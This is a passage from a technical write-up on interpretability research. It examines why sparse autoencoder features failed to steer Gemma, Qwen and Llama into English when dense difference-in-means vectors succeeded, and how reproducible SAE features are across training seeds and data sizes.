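The fidelity values in the last row limit what the feature results can show. Fidelity is 1 − ‖e‖/‖x‖, where x is the activation and e is the SAE's reconstruction error. In Llama, the norm of the error was 45–74% of the activation's norm, and the researchers found no feature that clearly belonged to one language, so they did not run the test. They ran it in Qwen and it failed, but that failure is hard to interpret because the SAE misses so much of the activation.

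These figures are based on the length of the error, so they cannot be compared with the "variance explained" that other papers report, which is based on squared length. An error half as long as the activation gives a fidelity of 0.5 but has only a quarter of the activation's squared length. The errors had at most 1% of the activation's squared length in Gemma, 7–30% in Qwen and 20–55% in Llama. The poor fidelity in Llama may help explain why the sum of all Llama Scope features steered so much worse than a plain difference in means.

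The dictionary could still miss the switch despite Gemma's high fidelity. If an activation has length 100 and r has length 10, an error of length 5 is only 5% of the activation's length but could contain half of r. The errors would have to point in a similar direction on most English-target prompts, since unrelated errors would cancel out in the average.

### Why features worked in other experiments

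Wong and colleagues steered the same base model with a few selected features and got the right language 72% of the time. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Failed switch to English | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Layer in Gemma 3 4B | Where the English switch appears (15–17) | 19 |
| Timing | Once, before the first output token | At the last token of every generation step |
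| Target language | English | Twelve other languages |
| Prompt | Names a competing language and gives five examples | Leaves the target language unnamed |

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the dense donors succeeded with a single edit. But a weak intervention may need repetition. Suppose each edit gives the model a 5% chance of starting to write in English, after which it stays in English. Repeating the edit over 20 tokens would then produce English 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of the time.

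In Chou and colleagues' experiments, single features worked best at about 70–85% of the model's depth, and the target language was always one other than English. Qian and Scherrer place the choice of a specific non-English language at about the same depth, 71% in Gemma 3. The successful experiments may therefore have used features of this later choice, while the failed test looked for features of an earlier bias towards English. Adding the English features at every generation step, or the successful features only once, would show which difference between the experiments matters most.

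These results do not show that language-specific neurons would work better than sparse features. Qian and Scherrer did not patch, amplify or switch off any neurons, and the vector that worked is a dense direction in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Attention may have brought much of the English signal to the final colon from earlier in the prompt. If so, changing neurons in the nearby feed-forward blocks could fail as well.

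### English as the exception

English features also look unusual in other experiments. Using their filter on Llama 3.1 8B, Wong and colleagues consistently found fewer features for English than for the other languages they analysed. Each of the other languages had one dominant feature, but the strongest English feature was barely active even on English text. This makes the near-zero effect of removing English features less surprising. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of English is entangled with general concepts and therefore spread over many features.

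Their filter could be partly responsible. It discards features that are active on random sequences of tokens, and a vocabulary built mostly from English text contains many English words. If a fifth of the tokens in the vocabulary activated an English feature, a random sequence of 30 tokens would contain at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The filter would then usually discard a real English feature along with the general ones, but would be much less likely to discard a Polish feature.

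Experiments on language-specific neurons gave similar results. Tang and colleagues found far fewer neurons for English than for any other language they tested, and switching off Llama's English neurons did not always stop it from answering in English. When Rahmanisa and colleagues tested Gemma 2, both amplifying the English neurons and setting them to zero favoured English, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

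Yet a dense direction easily produces English, as the difference in means showed in *CLaS-Bench* and again at a single position in Gemma 3. Finding units that are active only on English is harder, because text in other languages often includes English names, quotations and code. A unit that responds to English will also be active on that text, and so score worse on any test of exclusivity.

### Whether a retrained dictionary finds the same features

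A search for an English feature might fail more because of the dictionary searched than because of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

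Agreement also depended on the training recipe. It was higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier work with L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the amount of training data, using the same matching rule to compare SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with 5 to 50 million tokens against a reference trained on 500 million.

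| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the features did, so two dictionaries can both reconstruct activations well without containing the same features.

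The features that do not reappear may matter less individually. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Masking the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed.

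This could apply to the English switch. If each training run divides the same region differently, one dictionary might contain a recognisable English feature while another might spread the same signal over dozens of features. A measure of what many features can represent together, such as R², should then vary less between runs than a test of a few hand-picked features. Qian and Scherrer's negative result held in two dictionaries of different sizes, but they did not report a test with several random seeds.

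None of these three studies examined language features, so the 30% and 75% figures can't be applied directly to such features. Frequency doesn't reliably predict stability either. In GPT-2, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, which suggests that features for rare languages might be unstable. But Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature reappeared in their second model, although Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens.

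Agreement between SAEs in Gemma Scope is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Finding a similar French feature in SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 is therefore not an independent replication. An independent test would require training SAEs for the same layer from different seeds, then checking whether each contains a French feature and whether removing it does similar damage.
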